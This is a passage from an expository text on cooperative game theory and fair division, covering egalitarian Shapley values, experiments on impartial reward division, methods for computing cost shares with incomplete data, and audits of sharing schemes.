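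Paying each worker what he or she actually sells avoids judgements about unused ability, but Stovall shows that it can pay a better seller less than a worse one. If the weaker seller improves until she averages 3.1 cars on the busy shift, the manager should swap the two workers, because together they would sell 3.1 + 3 = 6.1 cars instead of 5 + 1 = 6. The stronger seller's pay then falls from 5 to 3, below her colleague's 3.1, although she is still better on both shifts. The Shapley value would give the stronger seller 4 and the weaker seller 2.1.

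### Mixing contribution with equality

Someone persuaded by both Ann's contribution and Cleo's need might look for a compromise. In 1996 Reinoud Joosten introduced the egalitarian Shapley values, which are weighted averages of the Shapley value, with weight $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and equal division, with weight $1-\delta$.

Van den Brink, Funaki and Ju (2013), in *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism*, give a way to calculate the shares for two people. Each person keeps a fraction $\delta$ of their solo output, and the two split the rest of the joint output equally. With $\delta=0.6$, Ann keeps 6 of her solo output of 10. She and Ben split the remaining 14, so she gets 13 and he gets 7.

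Suppose Ben learns to make 10 alone, and the pair makes 30. Each keeps 6 and gets half of the remaining 18, for a total of 15. Ann gains 2 although her contributions have not changed, and Ben keeps 8 of the 10 he added. He would refuse training that cost him 9 a day, but would take it under the Shapley value. In return, the mixture guarantees everyone a minimum. If Cleo joined the original workshop and added nothing, she would get 40% of an equal share, or 2.67. This minimum doesn't depend on need, so she would get the same if she were rich.

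Van den Brink and colleagues replace strong monotonicity with a weaker condition, under which a unit's share must not fall if neither total output nor any of its marginal contributions falls. If Ben lost his new skill, this condition would allow Ann's share to fall from 15 to 13, because there would be less to divide. Strong monotonicity would forbid this. Van den Brink and colleagues prove that the egalitarian Shapley values are the only rules that satisfy the weaker condition, full distribution, linearity and anonymity, which requires that a unit's share not depend on its name. These conditions exclude the perverse mixture that would give Ann 5 and Ben 15.

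The conditions do not determine $\delta$. Van den Brink and colleagues also describe a bargaining procedure that leads to these shares. The more likely talks are to break down, the more equal the division. This explains how a group might arrive at a particular $\delta$, but not which $\delta$ is fair.

### What impartial people choose

De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked people at Brown University to divide money among three others. The deciders could not keep any of it, so self-interest did not affect their choices. They saw how much each pair of recipients, and all three together, could make. A recipient alone always made nothing.

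The experiment had three versions, each with seven division problems. In the first, recipients earned imaginary objects by answering quiz questions. Objects that matched, such as a left and a right shoe, were worth money together. In the second, recipients got the same objects at random. In both of these versions, the experimenters carried out one randomly chosen decision from each session. In the third, deciders divided the fee of an imaginary musical trio, and nobody received the money.

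The three versions had 89, 112 and 85 deciders. De Clippel and Rozen left out 12 people who divided the money unequally even when the recipients' positions were identical, which left 274. The table shows average choices in four of the problems, with the musicians' fees divided by ten. Each cell lists the average amounts for the first, second and third recipients.

| What the recipients could make (dollars) | Shapley value | Quiz | Random objects | Musicians |
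|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second 60, other pairs 0, all three 60 | 30, 30, 0 | 24.30, 24.36, 11.34 | 22.94, 24.06, 13.00 | 24.85, 25.61, 9.54 |
| First with either other 40, other pair 0, all three 40 | 26.67, 6.67, 6.67 | 17.70, 11.42, 10.88 | 18.33, 11.15, 10.53 | 21.69, 8.93, 9.38 |
| First and second 80, first and third 60, second and third 40, all three 90 | 40, 30, 20 | 34.02, 29.04, 26.94 | 33.84, 29.96, 26.20 | 37.35, 29.59, 23.06 |
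| Any pair 40, all three 60 | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |

The averages lie close to a mixture of equal division and the Shapley value. The estimated weight on the Shapley value was 0.368 with the quiz, 0.369 with random objects and 0.613 for the musicians. Individuals varied much more than the averages. When de Clippel and Rozen matched people to the nearest of four weights, 5% in the quiz version, 11% in the random-object version and 20% in the musician version came closest to the pure Shapley value, while 38%, 51% and 20% came closest to equal division.

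Average choices respected symmetry. Among individual divisions that were not equal, 57% to 90% treated interchangeable recipients alike, depending on the problem and the version. Most deciders did not respect marginality. In the first problem in the table, the third recipient adds nothing to any coalition, so marginality requires a share of zero, as Aguiar and colleagues' argument shows. Only 27% to 35% of deciders gave this recipient nothing, and the average share was between 9.54 and 13 dollars.

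The second and fourth problems also test strong monotonicity. In both, the first recipient adds 40 to either of the others alone. The first recipient adds 40 to the other two together in the second problem but only 20 in the fourth, so strong monotonicity requires at least as large a share in the second. The average share was instead lower in the second problem with the quiz (17.70 against 20) and with random objects (18.33), though it was higher with the musicians (21.69). The total is also lower in the second problem, at 40 rather than 60, so the lower shares are consistent with the weaker condition of van den Brink and colleagues.

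Deciders gave almost the same rewards for objects that recipients had earned in a quiz as for objects they got by luck. The deciders didn't know how hard the quiz was or how the answers affected the values, so they may have regarded both kinds of object as luck. The similar rewards therefore don't necessarily show that they did not share Rawls's concern about unearned advantages.

### When people can also produce alone

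In *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, D'Eon and Larson (2020) asked online workers to divide gold among three imaginary players of a video game. In some cases, individual players could make something alone. They analysed responses from 75 people in one experiment and 74 in another.

These people gave far more weight to solo output than the Shapley value does. In one case, Alice and Bob could each make 2 alone, and Charlie could make nothing. Alice was by far the most useful partner. She made 38 with Bob and 40 with Charlie, while Bob and Charlie together made only 10. All three together made 60, and the Shapley value gave Alice 30 and the others 15 each. In cases like this, most choices lay between equal division and a split of 30 each for Alice and Bob and nothing for Charlie, as if only Alice and Bob's equal solo output mattered. Mixtures of equal division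 and the Shapley value described the choices poorly.

Other findings matched the earlier experiment. In the first experiment, 87% of the relevant divisions treated interchangeable players alike. In the second, only 11% gave nothing to a player who added nothing. D'Eon and Larson point out that people who rewarded such a player could not have been following strong monotonicity. But in 89% of divisions in the first experiment and 96% in the second, a player who contributed at least as much as another to every coalition got at least as much gold. Most people therefore seem to accept that those who contribute more should not get less, but reject the stricter idea that a person's reward should depend only on their own contributions.

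The setting affects the amounts. The weight on the Shapley value was about two-thirds higher with the musicians' story, although that version also had larger sums and no real payments. One of d'Eon and Larson's participants explained that players of such games usually split their loot equally, whatever each has done. Online workers in a hurry may also choose equal division because it is easy. Researchers can therefore use these experiments to identify patterns of judgement, but a firm can't use them to determine what weight its own employees would consider fair.

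These experiments also cannot show how a rule would affect behaviour. Participants divided small or imaginary sums among strangers and never had to work with them afterwards. Nobody could train, slack, hide information or leave in response to how the money was divided. An employee who approves of a generous minimum for a stranger may still resent paying for a colleague's.

Behrle notes that the experiments economists usually cite to show that people favor reward by contribution almost never involve people who are more productive together than apart. Participants mostly divide the sum of separate outputs, so each person's contribution can be measured on its own. Support for rewarding contribution in these experiments is therefore weak evidence about what people would think fair for Ann and Ben.

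## Applying and testing a rule when data are incomplete

Computing the Shapley value for Ann and Ben takes three figures: what Ann makes alone, what Ben makes alone and what they make together. With $n$ units it takes $2^n-1$ figures, one for every coalition except the empty one, so each extra unit roughly doubles the number needed. Ten units require 1,023 figures and twenty require more than a million.

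### Grouping units

The 18 municipalities in southern Sweden could form 262,143 coalitions, which Young and colleagues reduced to 63 by combining the municipalities into six groups. Each group's bill must then be divided among its members, and grouping can also change the group's total bill.

If the organisers treat the three cities as separate units, the Shapley value gives New York, Boston and Chicago savings of 60, 75 and 45 dollars. The shares change if one university sponsors both the New York and the Boston lectures and the organisers treat it as a single unit. The university saves 120 dollars without Chicago, and adding Chicago saves another 60, which the university and Chicago split equally. With the same fares, the university therefore gets 150 dollars instead of the combined 135 for New York and Boston, and Chicago gets 30 instead of 45.

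The difference comes from the overlap of −90 dollars that involves all three cities. Chicago bore a third of it before the merger and bears half of it afterwards. In general, if $d(R)$ is the weight of the elementary game for the set $R$, merging units $i$ and $j$ changes the share of another unit $k$ by

$$\sum_{R\ni i,j,k}\frac{d(R)}{|R|\,(|R|-1)}.$$

For Chicago this is −90/6 = −15. Merging two units doesn't change the others' bills if no gain or overlap depends on both of them together with an outsider. Two villages that share a well with each other and nothing with anyone else meet this condition. Planners who are unsure can try a second grouping and see how much the bills change.

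### Using the structure of the costs

Sometimes a few numbers determine the worth of every coalition. *The proportional Shapley value and an application* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2016) refers to the airport games of Littlechild and Owen (1973), in which each player is a landing, described only by the cost of the runway the aircraft needs. The cost of any group of landings is the cost of the most expensive runway needed by a landing in the group.

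Rank the $m$ aircraft types from least to most demanding. Let $c_k$ be the yearly cost of a runway for type $k$, with $c_0=0$, and let $n_k$ be its number of landings. The Shapley fee for one landing of type $j$ is

$$\varphi_j=\sum_{k=1}^{j}\frac{c_k-c_{k-1}}{n_k+\dots+n_m}.$$

As before, the landings that need an extension share its cost equally. The table shows how four of the eleven fees are calculated from Young's figures for Birmingham airport in 1968–69.

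| Aircraft type | Extra runway cost (pounds) | Landings that need it | Extra cost per landing | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fokker Friendship | 65,899 | 13,572 | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| Viscount 800 | 10,826 | 13,530 | 0.80 | 5.66 |
| Trident | 18,475 | 3,975 | 4.65 | 10.30 |
| Boeing 707 | 2,236 | 22 | 101.64 | 162.24 |

The Trident's fee is almost twice the Viscount's because most landings did not need the extension that the Trident required. The calculation needs only eleven costs and eleven landing counts, even though the number of coalitions of 13,572 landings has 4,086 digits.

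The formula assumes that a landing affects costs only through the runway it needs. At a congested airport, each landing also takes a slot that another aircraft could have used. The collection that Young edited includes a proposal by Michel Balinski and Francis Sand to auction such slots.

### Sampling orders of joining

If a computer can calculate the worth of any coalition but there are too many to go through, it can estimate the Shapley value from a sample.

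1. Put the units in a random order.
2. Let them join in that order, and record what each one adds.
3. Repeat this $m$ times and average each unit's additions.

Suppose each unit's contributions lie within a range of width $r$. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the probability that a unit's average misses its Shapley value by $\varepsilon$ or more to $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2/r^2}$. To keep the probability of any such miss among $n$ units to at most $\delta$, it is enough to draw

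$$m\ge\frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

orders. Suppose each of 18 towns adds between 0 and 10 million crowns to the cost of any group, and the planners want 95% confidence that every bill is within 0.5 million of the exact figure. The formula gives 200 × ln 720, or 1,316 orders. A hundred towns would need only 1,659, but halving the permitted error would quadruple either number.

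The sampled shares sum exactly to the total because the marginal contributions in each order do. They also respect marginality if the accountants keep the same sample of orders from year to year. With a new sample, Ann's pay could change by chance even if her contributions didn't. Identical units may get slightly different shares, so the accountants should average those shares.

Sampling saves computing time, but it doesn't help much when each figure requires an engineering study. The 1,316 orders for 18 towns could involve more than 15,000 different groups.

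### When some worths are unknown

Housman (2001), in *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games*, considers how to allocate joint output when the worths of coalitions of certain sizes are unknown. An earlier rule by Stephen Willson uses only the known sizes. For each known size, it subtracts the average worth of the coalitions without a given unit from the average worth of those with it. The unit's share is the sum of these differences divided by $n$. If all sizes are known, this gives the Shapley value.

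Housman uses an example to show how the rule can mislead. Six people make 120 together, and each makes nothing alone. Any five make 120 if they include the first person, and 60 otherwise. The first person and any one of the next four make 90 as a pair, while the first and sixth make 60. Any two of those four make 30, and the sixth makes nothing when paired with any of them. Nobody has measured groups of three or four.

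Willson's rule gives the first person 41, the middle four 17 each and the sixth 11. But if two separate groups can always make at least as much together as apart, every missing figure can be worked out. For example, the first, second, third and sixth people must make at least 90 together, because the first and second can make that much without the others. They can't make more than 90, because the fourth and fifth make 30 and all six make only 120. With the missing figures filled in, the Shapley value is 62 for the first person, 14 for each of the middle four and 2 for the sixth.

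If we make only the weaker assumption that an extra member never reduces output, the first person's Shapley value must be between 51 and 71. Planners can calculate such a range before they pay for more studies, and stop commissioning them when the range is narrow enough for the participants to accept.

Missing data also create a conflict between two reasonable requirements. Willson used a version of Young's monotonicity condition to single out his rule, but Housman shows that this condition is generally incompatible with giving the same final bills whether one divides costs or savings. If we know only the solo fares and the total fare for the lecture tour, New York, Boston and Chicago pay 60, 120 and 360 dollars when we apply Willson's rule to savings, but 120, 150 and 270 when we apply it to costs. Housman considers it more important that the bills be the same either way than that the rule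 satisfy the monotonicity condition.

### An audit for any sharing scheme

Anyone who can recalculate a scheme's shares from altered figures can test it without knowing the theory behind it.

1. Add up the shares and compare them with the total. A difference means that the scheme breaks full distribution. Repeat the test with the total 10% higher and 10% lower, because fixed charges may balance the books only at this year's figures.
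2. Find two units that contribute identically to every coalition, or create such a pair by copying one unit's figures to another. If their shares differ, the scheme breaks symmetry.
3. Choose a unit and a coalition that excludes it. Raise the coalition's worth by some amount, and raise its worth with the unit included by the same amount. The unit's contributions stay the same, so any change in its share breaks marginality. Start with the coalition of all the other units, since this also changes the total.
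4. Raise some of a unit's contributions without lowering any. If its share falls, the scheme breaks strong monotonicity and may reward the unit for doing worse. Try this once with the total rising and once with it falling, by reducing what the others can make without the unit more than the total.

For costs, a unit's share is its bill, and its contributions are what it adds to cost.

The test result can depend on the size of the cost change. On the modified Tennessee dam, power's bill falls only if the overrun exceeds about 0.05% of the project's cost. It makes sense to try changes of 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the total cost in both directions, stopping when splitting up the project would be cheaper, which on that dam happens at an overrun of only 0.9%.

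Young and colleagues give figures for three imaginary municipalities, and these figures are convenient for testing a rule. Separate water systems would cost 6.5 million dollars for A, 4.2 million for B and 1.5 million for C. A shared system would cost 10.3 million for A and B, 5.3 million for B and C, and 10.6 million for all three. A and C save nothing by cooperating without B. The table compares three ways of dividing the 10.6 million, including the separable costs–remaining benefits method used for dams.

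| Millions of dollars | By population | Separable costs–remaining benefits | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills for A, B and C | 7.07, 2.83, 0.71 | 6.02, 3.56, 1.02 | 6.03, 3.53, 1.03 |
| Savings of A and C | −0.57, 0.79 | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.47, 0.47 |
| A's bill if serving B and C costs 0.2 more, with or without A | 7.20 | 6.03 | 6.03 |
| A's bill if A adds 0.2 more to the cost of serving B and C, but the total falls by 0.2 | 6.93 | 6.07 | 6.10 |

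All three sets of bills sum to the total, apart from rounding. A and C contribute identically to savings, so dividing by population fails the second test. It also fails the third, because A pays more when only the others become more expensive to serve. In the fourth test, A's bill falls even though A adds more to the cost than before.

The separable costs–remaining benefits method fails only the third test here, by about 13,000 dollars. A cost overrun would not lower any municipality's bill as long as all three still made a positive contribution to savings, but the same method did lower the bill for power in the dam example. A method that passes a test for the changes tried may still fail it for others, and one failure is enough to show that the method breaks the condition.

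### Splitting the distance from the Shapley value

An outsider often sees only one set of payments and can't recalculate them. Aguiar and colleagues devised a method for this situation that measures how far the observed payments $\theta_i$ are from the Shapley values $\varphi_i$, where $i$ denotes the unit. The method requires knowing the worth of every coalition.

1. Replace the pay of identical units with their average, which gives $a_i$.
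2. Divide any undistributed output equally among all the units, which gives $b_i$.
3. Compare $b_i$ with the Shapley value.

The squared distance is then the sum of three parts:

$$\sum_i(\theta_i-\varphi_i)^2=\sum_i(\theta_i-a_i)^2+\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2+\sum_i(b_i-\varphi_i)^2.$$

The parts measure departures from symmetry, full distribution and marginality. They add up without cross terms because the first step's changes sum to zero within each set of identical units, while the later differences are the same for every member of a set. The second step changes everyone's pay by the same amount, and the remaining differences sum to zero.

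Aguiar, Pongou and colleagues (2018), in *An Index of Unfairness*, apply the method to an uncle who employs his nephew and an unrelated worker. Nobody makes anything alone. The uncle and either employee make 9, the two employees make 4, and all three together could make 10. The uncle lets his nephew work half the time, and the three receive only 7 in total.

| | Nephew | Worker | Uncle | Squared change |
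|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed pay | 2 | 1 | 4 | |
| After averaging identical workers | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| After distributing the missing 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |

The nephew's higher pay is the most visible unfairness, but lost output accounts for six-sevenths of the squared distance.

The result depends on a choice made in the second step. In another of their examples, two workers with Shapley values of 2 and 3 each pay half of their income in tax. The method attributes 96% of the squared distance to full distribution and 4% to marginality. The 4% arises because the method splits the missing 2.50 equally between the workers, although they paid 1 and 1.50 in tax.

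The marginality part is also harder to interpret than the other two. Suppose an outsider sees Ann and Ben receive 10 each. The squared distance from their Shapley values of 15 and 5 is 50, and the method attributes all of it to marginality. That is correct if they use equal division. But a rule that always lets Ann join first would also give them 10 each, and that rule satisfies marginality and violates symmetry. A nonzero marginality part therefore proves that the rule violates marginality only if we know that the rule always treats identical units alike and distributes the whole output.

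For rules that distribute all the output among three or more units, Aguiar and colleagues calculate how large the third part can be if the rule satisfies marginality. This limit relies on Khmelnitskaya's theorem about averages over random orders. She later withdrew the theorem, so the test based on the limit needs a new proof. The simpler test by Aguiar and colleagues, which checks for payments to a unit that never adds anything, does not depend on the theorem.

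### Linear contracts and experimental data

A linear contract pays a fixed rate for each hour or day of work, whatever the others do. If the rates are unrelated to contributions, the payments can depart from the Shapley value in all three ways. In *Measuring and Decomposing the Distance to the Shapley Wage Function*, Aguiar, Pongou and Tondji (2016) look for the rates that come closest to the Shapley value across all combinations of effort, and find that these rates break only the full distribution condition.

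Suppose Ann and Ben can each work or stay at home. Ann's Shapley value is 10 if she works alone and 15 if Ben works too, so the single daily rate closest to both values is 12.50. Ben's is 0 if he works alone and 5 if Ann works too, so his closest rate is 2.50. When both work, their rates add up to 15, which leaves 5 of their output of 20 undistributed. When Ann works alone, she is owed 12.50 but produces only 10.

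On the days when both work, the method correctly attributes the whole distance to full distribution. When Ann works alone, it attributes half the distance to marginality, although the contract satisfies marginality. This happens because the second step takes back 1.25 from both Ann and Ben, and Ben had received nothing.

The same payments can also break different conditions depending on who works that day. In another example from Aguiar and colleagues, a firm makes 1 if the employer, the employee, or both work. An employee who works gets 0.75 and the employer keeps the rest. If both work, they contribute equally, so the unequal pay breaks symmetry. If only the employee works, the employer gets 0.25 for adding nothing, which breaks marginality.

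Aguiar and colleagues suggested applying the method to de Clippel and Rozen's experiment on impartial division, but didn't report results. The published averages are enough for a rough calculation. In the quiz version of the problem where the third recipient added nothing, the squared distance between the average division and the Shapley value is about 193, of which unequal treatment of the first two recipients accounts for less than 0.01. In the problem where the first recipient could make 40 dollars with either of the others, the squared distance is about 121, of which unequal treatment accounts for 0.15.

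Marginality therefore accounts for nearly all of both distances. But averages can hide favouritism, because one decider's preference for the second recipient can cancel out another's for the third. Researchers would have to apply the method to each person's choices separately to measure how often people treat identical recipients differently.

### What organisations do

The 1981 study in which 80% of firms allocated some central costs to their divisions comes from a survey chapter by Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg in Young's collection. They concluded that methods from the theoretical literature had had little effect on accounting practice. The 80% figure is old and does not show which formulas the firms used, so it can't be used to estimate how common any particular rule is today. In 2017, Aguiar and colleagues described it as generally recognised that most real pay schemes depart from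 the Shapley value, though they did not survey employers.

Public utilities have also been slow to adopt economists' formulas. Young mentions Ramsey pricing, which raises prices furthest above marginal cost where customers respond least to price. Economists had written about it for more than fifty years, but the people who set rates had not generally accepted it. Nicolas Curien estimated that in French telephone pricing in the 1980s, businesses subsidised households and local calls subsidised long-distance ones. He noted that political and social considerations could outweigh the case for removing such subsidies.

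Simple formulas persist partly because people can check them. Biddle and Steinberg point out that accountants may be legally liable for the accuracy of financial statements, so they need objective and verifiable data. An auditor can check a headcount or an electricity meter, but not what a dam would have cost if it had not been designed for flood control. Young and colleagues make a similar point about the Swedish municipalities. Population is only a rough measure of a water system's benefit, but it is harder to dispute than a forecast of water use decades ahead.

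A more sophisticated formula may also affect the bills less than errors in the data do. For the three imaginary municipalities, the Shapley value and the separable costs–remaining benefits method differ by at most about 27,000 dollars on any bill, while a 1% error in the estimated cost of the joint system would be 106,000 dollars. This is a good reason not to spend much on choosing between these two sets of bills, but the two methods still create different incentives when costs change.

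Division by population is much further from both. It charges A 7.07 million dollars for a service A could provide for itself for 6.5 million. Division by water use would charge A 7.42 million. Planners who prefer a simple formula can at least compare each bill with the cost of a separate system, which takes only one extra estimate per participant.
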